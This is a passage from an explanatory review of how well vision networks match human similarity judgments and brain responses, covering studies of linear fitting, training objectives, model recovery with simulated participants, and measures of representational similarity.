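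Without fitting, no type of network was best on every dimension. ResNets with the cosine softmax loss did best on vehicles, where the image-text networks were among the worst. After fitting, the image-text networks and ViT-G/14 led on almost every dimension. These networks seem to have learned more of the information people use, but to have weighted it in ways that did not always suit the task.

Errors on easy triplets fit this explanation. Before fitting, networks trained on ImageNet chose a different image from people about 10% to 30% of the time on triplets where VICE indicates that people almost always agree. CLIP and ViT-G/14 made almost no errors on these triplets. CLIP's low unfitted scores must therefore come mainly from triplets where people are less sure and small differences in the weight of a feature can decide the answer.

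### Applying the fitted matrix to other judgments

The researchers also applied each matrix to two multi-arrangement datasets, the set of 118 ImageNet photographs and a set of 144 photographs, three from each of 48 object categories. Twenty people had arranged each set, and the transformation substantially improved the match with their arrangements on both. As with the THINGS triplets, networks that did well before the transformation tended to do well after it, with correlations of 0.749 and 0.519.

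This is much better than the result Peterson and colleagues got when they applied the weights from one image set to another. The most likely reason is that THINGS covers 1,854 kinds of object, so a fit to it has to preserve the features that separate animals from tools and food from vehicles.

The matrix also worked on a different task, so it cannot have captured only habits specific to odd-one-out trials. But these tests were not far out of distribution, because the photographs again showed mostly everyday things and both tasks encourage people to group objects by kind. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), a follow-up from the same group, points out that randomly chosen THINGS triplets mainly reflect broad categories, because three random objects rarely belong to the same one. A matrix fitted to these triplets mostly emphasises those categories.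 It would probably do well on any varied set of objects, but the two arrangement datasets do not test whether it would help with faces, drawings, textures or different breeds of dog.

Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge two limits in their study. They used networks that other people had trained, often in different ways, and the controlled groups only partly make up for this. They also tested only linear transformations, so the fitted scores do not show the most that could be recovered from each network.

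### Later tests of the role of objective and size

*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) used the THINGS photographs to study learning instead of similarity. In one task, 91 people learned which of two cartoon dinosaurs would like each pictured object, based on a hidden rule about a single property, such as how metallic the object was. In the other, 82 people chose between pairs of pictures to earn points. The researchers trained a simple linear learner on the features from each of 86 networks, giving it the correct answers trial by trial, and measured how well its predictions matched people's choices.

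CLIP networks took the top seven places in the first task and the top six in the second. They had also trained on far more images than most of the others, so the researchers compared networks of the same size trained on the same set of about 15 million captioned images. CLIP's image-text objective beat SimCLR at every size, and a combination of the two did best. This supports the 2023 finding that the objective itself matters, although captions carry information that the altered copies of photographs used by SimCLR do not.

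The two studies disagree about the effect of network size. Demircan and colleagues found that larger networks predicted people's choices better, with a correlation of 0.48. But that figure pools all the vision networks without holding the objective or training images fixed, so it doesn't disprove the finding that the three ResNets scored about the same regardless of size. It is still a reason not to conclude that size never matters, particularly outside the networks trained on ImageNet.

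In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) reduced each of 162 networks to 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks. Neither step used human judgments. Networks whose dimensions were more widely shared also matched the THINGS odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. Within each network, the more widely shared half of the dimensions predicted 42% of choices on average, compared with 37% for the other half.

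Mahner and colleagues found that none of architecture, objective, training data or size could account for how widely a network's dimensions were shared with other networks. This does not contradict Muttenthaler and colleagues, who measured how much networks resemble people rather than one another. Several of Mahner and colleagues' comparisons were also small, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected. One that varied the self-supervised objective used ten networks, and one that compared SimCLR, CLIP and their combination used nine.

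The objective did matter in their largest test of it, which compared ResNet-50 networks trained on different visual tasks with the same images. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, and those trained on two-dimensional tasks, such as removing noise from an image, had the least widely shared. Overall, the claim that the objective affects the match with people has held up better than the claim that architecture and size do not.

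More recently, Born and colleagues used judgments of ImageNet photographs in which people picked the two images most similar to a central one. They converted these into odd-one-out triplets, with the central image as context, and fitted a linear map to networks trained by classification, image-text matching and self-supervision. The map also improved all three kinds of network on held-out trials. Letting the similarities change with the central image improved them further, so part of the gap that remains after an ordinary linear fit may come from giving each image one fixed vector.

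### Multimodal models that answer questions

Since 2023, researchers have also put the question directly to multimodal models, which accept pictures and reply in text. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) showed 30 of these models three numbered THINGS photographs at a time and asked which was the odd one out. They also scored 15 image networks on the same 500 triplets by cosine similarity, without fitting.

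The best image network was a CLIP model, which matched the human choice on 49.8% of triplets. Ten of the 23 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better, led by GPT-5.5 at 56.2%. With 500 triplets, each score has a margin of error of up to about 4.4 points either way, so the ranking of models with similar scores is unreliable. Newer versions did not always score higher. GPT-5.4 scored 39.2%, compared with 53.1% for GPT-5.

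Athreya and Malladi compared the models with the most common human choice, so these percentages should not be compared with the 67.2% ceiling. They used a ceiling of 86.3%, which reflects how consistently people answer when they judge a triplet again. GPT-5.5 reaches 65% of this ceiling and CLIP reaches 58%.

All seven open-weight models scored below 39%, the score for always choosing the first picture. Yet they contain image networks of a kind that does better when the odd one out is chosen by cosine similarity. LLaVA-1.5, for example, uses a CLIP image network but scored 32.2%, so its answers do not show how that network arranges the photographs. Good answers from the commercial models may not show this either, since they may come from reasoning about the objects after recognising them.

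Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, tested models on 360 photographs of rocks from 30 geological categories, a much less familiar kind of picture. They asked multimodal models to rate the visual similarity of every pair from 1 to 9. For CLIP networks and ordinary classifiers, they computed the distance between each network's vectors for the two photographs. When they averaged the similarities by category, the multimodal models agreed with people best, followed by CLIP networks and then classifiers. For single pairs, the correlations were modest for every model, probably because most pairs had only one or two human ratings.

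The researchers then recovered eight dimensions from each model's similarities and rotated and rescaled them to match human dimensions as closely as they could. Even after this fit, the red-green dimension was almost absent from the ResNet-50 classifier (correlation 0.01) and the CLIP network (0.09). Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight multimodal model, reached 0.75. Lightness, grain size and shininess were strongly present in all the model types.

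Language-trained networks also have an advantage on the rock photographs, which are very different from the everyday objects in THINGS. But only the multimodal models received an instruction to judge visual similarity. That instruction can direct a model towards colour and texture, whereas the other networks represent each image with the same fixed vector for every purpose. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of training on images and text from the effect of the instruction.

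## Nine networks fitted to human visual cortex: separating training from fitting

To measure what training contributes to a network's match with people, researchers need to score the same network before any training. Peterson, Jozwik, Muttenthaler and their colleagues did not do this in their studies of similarity judgments. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, scored nine networks untrained and trained, each with and without a fit to human data. Their human data came from brain scans, so the results may not carry over to the similarities that people report. But their design separates training from fitting more clearly than any of the judgment experiments described so far.

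### The brain data and the networks

The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings from 24 adults. fMRI tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The participants saw 62 colour pictures of faces, bodies, objects and places on a grey background. They pressed a button whenever a picture appeared twice in a row, but did not otherwise compare the pictures.

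The main analysis concerns the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing that responds strongly to objects and faces. Each picture produces a pattern of activity across the voxels of IT, and the distances between these patterns form a dissimilarity matrix of 1,891 picture pairs for each participant. The researchers estimated each distance from separate scanning runs so that noise in a single run could not be mistaken for a difference between pictures.

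All nine networks were convolutional ImageNet classifiers, with between 8 layers (AlexNet) and 201 (DenseNet-201) and between 1.2 million and 138 million parameters. To make the untrained copies, the researchers replaced each layer's weights with random numbers that had the same mean and spread, so the copies kept nothing else the networks had learned.

### A fit in two stages

Some layers have over a million units, far too many to weight separately with only 62 pictures. So the researchers first recorded each layer's responses to 3,020 other photographs from Ecoset, a collection built around common concrete nouns. From these responses, without using any brain data, they then found the layer's first 100 principal components, the independent directions along which its responses varied most.

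Each component assigns a single value to each of the 62 pictures, and the differences between these values form a dissimilarity matrix for that component. In the first stage of the fit, the researchers combined a layer's 100 matrices into one, with weights chosen to predict the IT matrix as closely as possible. In the second stage, they combined the resulting layer matrices in the same way to get one matrix for the whole network. The predicted dissimilarity of pictures i and j is

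d̂ᵢⱼ = Σₗ vₗ Σₖ wₗₖ dᵢⱼₗₖ

Here dᵢⱼₗₖ is the difference between the two pictures on component k of layer l, wₗₖ is that component's weight within its layer, and vₗ is the layer's weight. No weight can be negative. The fit can strengthen, weaken or drop a component, but it cannot mix components into new ones as Muttenthaler and colleagues' full matrix can.

For each test, the researchers set aside 12 pictures and 5 people. They fitted all the weights to the remaining pictures and people, predicted the dissimilarities among the 12 pictures, and correlated these predictions with each held-out person's matrix. They repeated this 200 times for each of 1,000 random resamplings of the data. Because the resampling drew some pictures more than once, a typical fit used only about 27 different pictures, and more data might have raised the fitted scores.

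This held-out test is strict, since neither the test pictures nor the people tested were used in the fitting, but it is not out-of-distribution. Fourteen of the 62 pictures are faces with closely matched pose, lighting and colour, so some test pictures looked much like pictures in the fitting data.

### What training and fitting each added

Storrs and colleagues report their results as shares of the explainable variance. They squared each network's rank correlation with the IT matrices and divided the result by the squared correlation at the noise ceiling. The table shows the averages for the nine networks.

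| | Features as the network left them | Features reweighted to match IT |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12% | 21% |
| Trained on ImageNet | 19% or 21% | 48% |

The study's two main percentages are increases from different baselines. Training raised the explained share by 57%, from 12% in untrained networks to 19% in trained ones, both without reweighting. Reweighting the trained networks raised it by a further 124%, from 21% to 48%. The paper puts the trained networks' share before reweighting at 19% in one calculation and 21% in the other. If 19% is right, reweighting increased the share by about 150%.

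Most of the gain requires both training and reweighting. Of the 36 percentage points between the lowest and highest scores, training alone supplies 7, reweighting alone supplies 9, and the other 20 appear only when a network has both. These results therefore don't show that fitting matters twice as much as training. Reweighting took the untrained networks only from 12% to 21%, an increase of 73%. Among reweighted networks, the trained ones explain more than twice as much as the untrained ones, so training appears just as powerful when its effect is measured after fitting.

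Even the scores without reweighting are partly fitted, because the researchers used brain data to decide how much each layer counts. An unfitted score has to come from a single layer. Training improved single-layer scores surprisingly little. In four of the nine networks, no layer matched IT significantly better after training than before, and every layer of every network fell short of the noise ceiling.

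Some of the gain from fitting did not depend on brain data. When the researchers kept the 100 components of each layer but weighted them equally, the trained networks' correlation with IT rose by 25.5%, which means they explained nearly 60% more variance. Choosing the weights to match IT then added roughly another 40%. Much of the 124% therefore came from discarding the minor directions in which a layer's responses vary. Tarigopula and colleagues also improved the match with similarity judgments by deleting features, but they used the judgments to choose which ones.

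### Differences between architectures disappear

Before reweighting, the trained networks differed in how well they matched IT. In 8 of the 36 pairs, the gap was larger than expected from the variation among human participants. After reweighting, no pair differed by that much. Neither a network's depth nor its ImageNet accuracy predicted its match with IT, with or without reweighting, although nine networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

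Three of the fitted networks did not differ significantly from the lower bound of the noise ceiling, but a study with 62 pictures and 24 people can easily miss a real difference. On average, the fitted networks explained only about half of the explainable variance.

The fit worked about as well when the researchers repeated the analysis for the primary visual cortex (V1), where the cortex begins to process what the eyes see. The geometry of the 62 pictures in V1 correlates only weakly with their geometry in IT, yet all nine networks matched V1 well once the weights favoured earlier layers. After reweighting, the best match came about 48% of the way through the network for V1 and 70% for IT. Without reweighting, the figures were 59% and 56%, and the difference was not significant. In these data, the often-reported pattern of early layers resembling early visual areas and late layers resembling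 late ones appeared only after the fit.

### Right features in the wrong proportions

Storrs and colleagues suggest that a trained network may have "the right features in the wrong proportions". They imagine two networks that have learned to detect lines at various angles. One has about the same number of units for every angle, while in the other most units detect a single angle. They have the same kinds of feature, but they will disagree about how similar two pictures are. Reweighting the features can correct this.

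ImageNet training seems to provide features that matter to IT, but not in the right balance. The main evidence is that reweighting helped the trained networks much more than the untrained ones. If fitting could produce a good match from any large set of features, training would have made little difference.

The imbalance has several possible causes. ImageNet has no category for people or faces, whereas human vision has to support social interaction, navigation and memory as well as naming objects. The scanner may also pick up some features more strongly than others, so even a perfect model of IT might need some reweighting to match the recordings. *Representation Biases* points to another cause in the networks themselves, which tend to represent some features more strongly than others depending on the features' complexity and frequency in the training data.

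Reweighting still leaves half of the explainable variance unexplained, and the networks may lack some of the features needed to account for it.

Storrs and colleagues advise researchers to decide whether to fit based on what they want to learn. Someone who wants to know how complex the features in a brain area are can compare fitted layers, because the proportions of those features don't matter for that question. Someone who wants to know which architectures, objectives or training images produce human-like proportions should rely on unfitted scores. The rise from 12% to 19% is therefore more relevant to what training achieves by itself than the final 48%, even though the 12% and 19% figures both include fitted layer weights.

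All nine networks had the same objective and almost the same training images, so the study shows that a fit can erase differences between architectures but doesn't test whether it can erase differences between objectives. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' study, one such difference remained after a linear fit, with the contrastive networks still five points ahead of the non-contrastive ones. The comparison with untrained networks also doesn't show that the gain depends on classification, because another objective might have produced the same gain from the same photographs.

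Later work shows that factors besides the training objective affect how closely a network resembles the human brain. Raugel and Szafraniec (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained many versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer, from scratch using the same training method. They varied the size of the network, the amount of training and the kind of image (ordinary photographs, satellite images or biological images), and all three affected the resemblance.

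### Why fitted networks score alike

When very different networks reach nearly the same score after fitting, the fitting may obscure real differences between them, or the networks may have learned much the same features.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, favour the view that networks learn the same features. They compared networks with different architectures, tasks and training images, and found that the dimensions most similar to human brain responses were the ones that most networks share. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these shared dimensions barely changed its representational similarity to the brain.

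Mahner and colleagues found a similar pattern in recordings from two macaques. They took most of their networks from a large survey of what shapes visual representation in brains and machines (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024). Networks whose dimensions were more widely shared predicted activity in macaque IT more accurately, with a correlation of 0.74. If these shared features account for most of the match, many objectives that lead a network to learn them could do about equally well.

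There is also evidence that fitting hides real differences between networks. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) used linear regression to predict recordings from macaques with a wide range of trained architectures. In three of four brain areas, including IT, the architectures' scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect. To test whether regression could identify the right architecture, they used a form of model recovery, replacing the brain with a network whose design they knew.

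Regression usually picked the right architecture, but not always. When ResNet-18, which has no feedback connections, stood in for the brain, the best match for some layers was CORnet-S, which has them. A researcher who got this result from real recordings would have wrongly inferred that the brain area uses feedback. Centered kernel alignment, a measure closely related to representational similarity analysis that involves no fitting, ranked the correct architecture first every time, though sometimes only narrowly. The simulated recordings contained no noise, so identifying the right architecture should be harder with real brains.

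A fitted score can hide the effect of training. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used scans of eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs several times. The researchers identified the dimensions of each person's brain response that reappeared reliably across viewings. They then used linear fits to predict the responses from trained networks, untrained networks and other people's brains, and measured how much of the reliable dimensions each prediction recovered.

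The researchers found 29 cases in which a trained network and an untrained copy predicted the responses almost equally well. In 21 of these, the trained network recovered more of the reliable dimensions, and the difference was larger than nearly all of those between human brains with similarly close scores. Training therefore had an effect that the prediction scores did not show. The researchers examined only early and intermediate visual areas, so the result may not hold for IT.

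### Testing the fit in both directions

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, argue that a flexible comparison can still distinguish between models. Brains differ, so even a perfect model of one brain would need some adjustment to predict another. They propose allowing only as much flexibility as is needed to predict one individual's brain from another's. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) also judges models against the agreement between individuals, and stresses that each choice of measure creates a different test.

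In human fMRI data, Thobani and colleagues found that ridge regression predicted one person's responses from another's better than stricter methods that match individual units, and was also better at telling brain areas apart. A very strict method can be poor at this because it can fail to recognise the same area in two people.

The researchers also run the regression in both directions, predicting the brain from the network and the network from the brain. Most studies only predict the brain. A network can do well on that test even if it has many features that the brain lacks, because the regression can give those features little weight. Regression in the other direction reveals these extra features because brain activity predicts them poorly.

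The networks had different training objectives, including categorisation and a self-supervised objective. Some also had a spatial objective, which encourages neighbouring units on a simulated sheet of cortex to respond alike. The usual regression from network to brain scored them all about the same. The regression from brain to network gave widely different scores, and self-supervised networks with a moderate spatial objective scored highest. Earlier work had found that these networks also best reproduce the layout of the visual cortex.

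This is direct evidence that a one-way fit can hide differences between objectives as well as architectures. It is less certain that the two-way test picks the right model, because nobody knows which model is right for a real brain. Thobani and colleagues note that recordings capture only a sample of the brain's neurons, which could distort the regression from brain to network. A feature might then seem absent from the brain only because the recording missed the neurons that carry it.

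## Twenty networks and simulated participants: can a fitted comparison find the right model?

Human data alone cannot show whether a fitted comparison tends to pick the right model, because nobody knows which model is right for a real person. Researchers can test this with simulated participants, whose answers are generated by a known network. They can then count how often the analysis ranks that network first, as a sound analysis should. This check, called model recovery, serves roughly the same purpose when comparing many models as a statistical power calculation does in an ordinary experiment. Avitan and Golan applied it to the linear fit of the THINGS judgments, where a classifier and an image-text network had nearly tied.

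### From a network to a simulated participant

The study compared 20 networks: eleven classifiers, six self-supervised networks and three image-text networks. For each one, it fitted a full matrix W to about 4.5 million human judgments. After fitting, the best network, OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, matched 59.6% of human choices on new photographs, and the worst, Inception-ResNet-v2, matched 50.7%.

A fitted network gives each picture in a triplet a probability of being the odd one out. A participant simulated from that network picks one picture at random according to those probabilities. The consistency of the answers depends on the temperature, T, which divides the three similarities before the softmax turns them into probabilities.

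In the example of the lemon, the tennis ball and the banana, the fitted features made the ball the odd one out with a probability of 0.88 when T = 1. When T = 2, the probabilities are 0.72 for the ball, 0.27 for the banana and 0.01 for the lemon. The ball is still the most likely choice, but the simulated participant picks another object more often.

Avitan and Golan used 1,000 triplets, each judged by about 30 people, to set each network's temperature. They adjusted the temperature until the network's most probable answer had an average probability of 67.8%, the human noise ceiling. Every simulated participant was therefore about as inconsistent as a group of real people, regardless of how well its network had predicted their judgments.

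One network then generated answers to a new set of triplets made from the THINGS photographs. The researchers fitted a new W to these simulated answers for each of the 20 networks, including the generator, without using what they already knew about the generator. This mimics a real experiment, in which nobody knows how a participant weights different features. The generator has exactly the right features, but the researchers must estimate their weights again from noisy answers.

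As in the human study, the researchers tested the networks on photographs that were not used in the fitting. Recovery succeeded if the generator predicted the test answers better than the other 19 networks did. At each of 18 data sizes, the researchers ran 600 simulated experiments, using 30 random sets of triplets for each of the 20 generators.

### The penalty on the fit

All these fits used Avitan and Golan's own penalty. When it is too strong, it returns a network to its unfitted geometry, whereas the usual penalty would reduce the network to guessing. The formula is

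R(W) = min over γ of ‖W − γI‖² = ‖W‖² − (tr W)²/p

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, I is the identity matrix, tr W is the sum of W's diagonal entries and p is the number of features. The best γ is the average diagonal entry. For W = diag(1, 2), γ is 1.5 and the penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. For W = diag(2, 2), the penalty is zero because doubling every feature leaves the geometry unchanged. The usual penalty would be 5 for the first matrix and 8 for the second, so the harmless change would get the larger penalty.

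The two penalties led to about equally accurate predictions of human judgments when the researchers chose the penalty strength well. But the new penalty is smaller for a network whose original geometry is already close to the target.

### How often the right network came first

Picking a network at random would be right 5% of the time. With a few thousand simulated triplets, the fitted comparison identified the right network less than 20% of the time. With 100,000, a fairly typical size for this kind of behavioural experiment, its accuracy was still below 50%. Accuracy levelled off below 80%, even with 4.2 million triplets.

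More data of the same kind would probably not have helped. The largest simulations already had more data for fitting than the real judgments provide, because splitting the photographs leaves only about 1.3 million of the 4.5 million human judgments for fitting. They also had about half a million test triplets in each round, so luck in the test answers could change a score by less than a tenth of a point.

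The number of parameters might explain the poor recovery, since a larger matrix W might fit any participant's answers. The networks' final layers ranged from 512 to 4,096 units, so W had about 262,000 entries for the smallest and nearly 17 million for the largest. To test this explanation, the researchers reduced every network to its first 500 principal components, which gave each one a matrix of 250,000 entries, but recovery did not improve.

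They also repeated the simulations with ten more networks, nine of which had learned from images paired with text or other data. With 30 candidates, recovery levelled off near 70%. The researchers then loosened the criterion so that the winner only had to share the generator's class of objective (supervised, unsupervised or image-text). Even with 4.2 million triplets, the winner met this criterion only 73.7% of the time, compared with roughly 36% by chance. The corresponding figure for telling convolutional networks from vision transformers was 70.3%.

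The 73.7% is more discouraging than it looks, because it includes every case in which the exact network came first, and that happened about 70% of the time. When the wrong network won, it usually had a different kind of objective from the right one. This makes the fitted comparison less useful for studying objectives than one that confused only close relatives, such as two ImageNet classifiers.

### What the fit does to the geometry

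To find the cause, Avitan and Golan computed each network's dissimilarity matrix for the 1,854 photographs before and after the fit to human judgments. They defined the network's shift as one minus the correlation between the two matrices. They also included VICE, the statistical model built directly from the judgments, as a stand-in for human geometry.

Before the fit, the matrices of different networks typically correlated at between 0.2 and 0.5. The fit made them much more alike by moving them all towards VICE. The networks that generated the simulated answers had therefore already lost some of their differences.

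Four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on data they had generated themselves. EfficientNet-B7, NASNet-Large and Inception-ResNet-v2 were among those that often lost, and all three had large shifts (0.55, 0.52 and 0.62, respectively).

The researchers then used regression to explain the margin by which a generator beat each rival. The margin was smaller the more the fit had changed the generator (standardised coefficient −0.23) and larger the more it had changed the rival (0.50). A generator that needs a large correction to resemble people has to relearn that correction from the simulated answers, while a rival that started closer to human geometry may need a smaller one.

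The third reliable predictor was the effective dimensionality of the generator's fitted features:

ED = (Σ λₖ)² / Σ λₖ²

where λₖ is the variance of the features along their k-th principal component. If four components have equal variance and the rest have none, ED is 4. If a single component has all the variance, ED is 1. Generators with a higher ED after fitting were harder to recover (−0.46), probably because their answers depend on many small differences, and noisy choices reveal little about any one of them.

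The evidence is firmer for the shift than for dimensionality. When the researchers replaced ED with another estimate of dimensionality, the effect of dimensionality was no longer significant, while both effects of the shift remained. The regression had 11,400 rows, but these came from only 20 networks, so the size of every effect is quite uncertain.

### Why one CLIP network won so often

CLIP ResNet-50 repeatedly, and wrongly, came first on answers that other networks had generated. It also has the smallest shift of the 20, at 0.17, which, judging by the regression, may help explain these errors. All the generators had been fitted to the same human judgments, so all the simulated answers came from roughly human-like geometries. CLIP ResNet-50 was near that region before any fitting, so it needed only a small adjustment to match almost any of the generators, and small adjustments incur little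 penalty.

CLIP also has the lowest fitted dimensionality, at 16, compared with 218 for EfficientNet-B7. That should make CLIP easier to recover when it is the true source. It is less clear that low dimensionality helps CLIP win when another network is the source, because the regression showed no reliable effect of a rival's dimensionality.

CLIP ResNet-50 also came first on the real human judgments, but that result now carries less weight because the same network often wins when a different network generated the answers. The bias partly reflects CLIP ResNet-50's training, which gave it a fairly human-like geometry. Only ViT-L/16, a classifier, had a higher unfitted score. The fitted score turns this advantage into wins over networks that should have beaten it on their own data.

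### Accuracy against identifiability

If flexibility causes the errors, restricting W should reduce them. Avitan and Golan compared the unfitted features with features transformed by a diagonal W, a full W, or a narrow W that compresses them into a few dimensions. The table gives the 20 networks' accuracy on the human judgments. The narrow W in the table has 30 columns.

| Form of W | Entries to fit for 1,024 features | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest |
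|---|---|---|---|
| None (unfitted) | 0 | 43.2% | 36.9%, 53.7% |
| Diagonal | 1,024 | 49.4% | 39.9%, 55.8% |
| Narrow | 30,720 | 55.7% | 51.2%, 59.4% |
| Full | 1,048,576 | 55.5% | 50.7%, 59.6% |

As the fit becomes more flexible, accuracy tends to rise and model recovery falls. Fitting also shrinks the gap between the best and worst networks from 16.8 points to 8.9, which makes them harder to tell apart. The narrow matrix achieves the whole gain in accuracy with about 3% of the full matrix's entries, so the full matrix's extra flexibility seems to add very little on these data.

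The scores also suggest that a gap reported earlier may have come from the fit rather than from what the objectives had taught the networks. Muttenthaler and colleagues had found that two self-supervised ResNet-50s, Barlow Twins and SwAV, stayed four to six points behind a ResNet-50 classifier after the linear fit, suggesting that they lacked information that people use. In Avitan and Golan's fit, the three networks score 55.6%, 56.2% and 55.6%. The newer fit used about three times as many judgments and a different penalty, and either might explain the change. The contrastive ResNet-50s from the earlier study are not among the 20, so these scores don't allow an exact repeat of that comparison.

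The high recovery of unfitted models also needs careful interpretation. In these simulations, the generator and its rivals always had the same flexibility, so an unfitted generator was compared only with unfitted rivals. Its predictions were exactly right by construction, so with enough test triplets it was almost certain to be selected. The simulations did not test the case where people have one network's features in different proportions. An unfitted comparison could then easily select another network whose proportions happened to be closer.

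### Why some fitting may be necessary

That case is realistic, because even two people's brains do not match without adjustment. Thobani and colleagues note that one person's neocortex can have up to twice as many neurons as another's, and that even the number of identifiable brain areas varies. No single network could match all these brains unit by unit.

People's perceptions also differ systematically. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) give examples ranging from colour blindness to the effects of learning to read, and argue that such differences reflect each person's biology and experience and should not count as noise.

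A small study suggests that a restrained fit can capture such differences. Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments*, began with DreamSim, a similarity model already trained on the judgments of many people. Eight participants had each arranged the same 100 photographs by similarity. For each participant the researchers fitted one weight for each of DreamSim's 1,792 features, with a penalty of

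λ (1/D) Σ (wₖ − 1)²

where D is the number of features. The penalty pulls every weight towards 1, the value that leaves DreamSim unchanged, so it has the same purpose as Avitan and Golan's.

The researchers then used these personal versions to adjust eight models, each predicting one participant's brain activity from a picture. Adjusting the brain models to the original DreamSim made them agree better with their participants' judgments, but only adjusting them to the personal versions reproduced which participants judged alike. With only eight people, this is modest evidence, and it concerns whether a fit can describe a person, not whether it can identify the right network.

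### When the true model is missing

Avitan and Golan's percentages come from one task and one set of networks. Recovery would be higher with fewer or more varied candidates, and presumably lower with more candidates. They tested choices among pictures, so their results don't directly estimate recovery for brain recordings, which contain many continuous measurements at once.

A deeper limit is that the simulations always included the correct model among the candidates. No existing network is an exact copy of human vision, so in a real comparison every candidate is wrong, and the useful question is which network, or which kind of network, is closest. Passing a recovery test is necessary for answering that question but not sufficient.

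In Han and colleagues' simulations with the right architecture among the candidates, regression sometimes missed it, while centered kernel alignment, which involves no fitting, always found it. In a further test, they replaced the brain with VGG-13, ResNet-34 or ViT-L/16 and removed that architecture from the candidates. They then tested whether scores at least differed between 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers.

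The two families' scores overlapped heavily. The difference between them was not significant for 10 of the layers tested when using regression, and for 15 when using centered kernel alignment. Avoiding a fit therefore helped when the right architecture was available but gave no clear advantage when it was not, which is the situation researchers face.

Photographs and realistic images of objects separated the right architecture from the wrong ones better than pictures of texture and noise did. This was true even for early layers, although neuroscientists often use texture and noise to study early visual areas. Han and colleagues also noticed that AlexNet predicted recordings from monkeys about as well as it predicted another copy of AlexNet. Regression scores for the brain may therefore be close to the method's maximum, and even a much better model might not score noticeably higher.

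The two studies' success rates are hard to compare. Han and colleagues used noise-free activations, and their stand-in networks kept their own geometry. Avitan and Golan first fitted every generator to human judgments and added human levels of inconsistency, both of which make it harder to recover the right model. Han and colleagues also varied only the architecture, so they could not test whether fitting hides the effect of the training objective.

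### Ways to restrict the fit

Several groups have looked for a comparison that is strict enough to tell networks apart. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, compared 35 ImageNet-trained networks with one another and asked how well four measures separate them into families, defined by architecture and by whether training used labels. They scored each measure with

d′ = (μ within − μ between) / √[½(σ² within + σ² between)]

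where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the similarity scores for pairs within one family and for pairs from two different families. A high d′ means that relatives look clearly more alike than strangers.

Representational similarity analysis without fitting did best, with a d′ of 3.95. Soft matching, which pairs up individual units, reached 3.59. Procrustes alignment, which can rotate a representation but not stretch it, reached 3.03, and an unrestricted linear map reached only 2.02. Similarity analysis and soft matching also reliably separated networks trained with labels from networks of the same architecture trained without them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed families should differ, and that networks from different families may sometimes have learned the same thing.

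*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports the same pattern and takes seriously the possibility that the information a linear map can extract is more alike across network families than their geometry is. If so, a linear fit hides differences between training objectives because the objective affects what a network learns less than how the network arranges it. The fitted score would then be a reasonable measure of whether networks hold similar information, but a poor measure of whether they arrange it similarly.

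Thobani and colleagues argue that accuracy and identifiability need not conflict. Their rule is that a map between individuals should be only as flexible as the differences between them require. To test it, they trained copies of an AlexNet from different random starts and treated them as a population of animals. Linear regression predicted one copy from another only moderately well in the middle layers, because the nonlinear step at the end of each layer disturbs an otherwise linear relationship. They predicted the copies more accurately, and distinguished layers better, with a map that undoes this step, applies a linear transformation and then redoes the step. A much more flexible map was no more accurate than this map and distinguished layers less well, and soft matching was worse at both.

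This does not refute Avitan and Golan, because telling layers apart within a population of near-identical networks is a different test from choosing among 20 rival models that can each be fitted to the same answers. In recordings from mice, Thobani and colleagues found that stricter methods separated rival models more when predicting the brain from the model, but less when predicting the model from the brain, so strictness alone did not determine how well a method separated the models. Their result does show that a fit can have the wrong form as well as too much freedom.

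A similar rule for judgments would measure how much W must change to turn one person's similarities into another's, and allow a network no more change than that. The personal weights that Chong and colleagues fitted are a step in this direction, but eight people are too few to set the limit. Avitan and Golan suggest constraints based on differences between individuals, features that cannot be negative and so cannot cancel one another, and fits that account for the uncertainty in each weight. They did not test these in their simulations.

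They also recommend choosing pictures more carefully. In simulations for *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), controversial stimuli gave better model recovery than randomly sampled ones. Using pictures that are merely unusual is riskier. When Nakamura and colleagues applied their brain-recovery measure to synthetic images, a vision transformer with random weights scored highly, perhaps because its architecture alone made it respond to such images in a brain-like way.

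## Image distortions: do fitted measures hold on distortions they were not fitted to?

Perceptual similarity, in the narrow sense, is how alike an image and a distorted copy of it look. Engineers need measures of it to tune image compression and restoration, and they have fitted many networks to human judgments of distorted images. Distortions also make it easy to test whether a fit generalises, because researchers can fit a network to some kinds of distortion and test it on others. They can also use the fitted network itself to compute new kinds.

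### Choosing between two damaged copies

For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), Zhang, Isola and colleagues collected about 484,000 judgments from online workers. On each trial, a worker saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted copies, and chose the copy closer to the original. They kept the patches small so that people would judge low-level appearance more than meaning.

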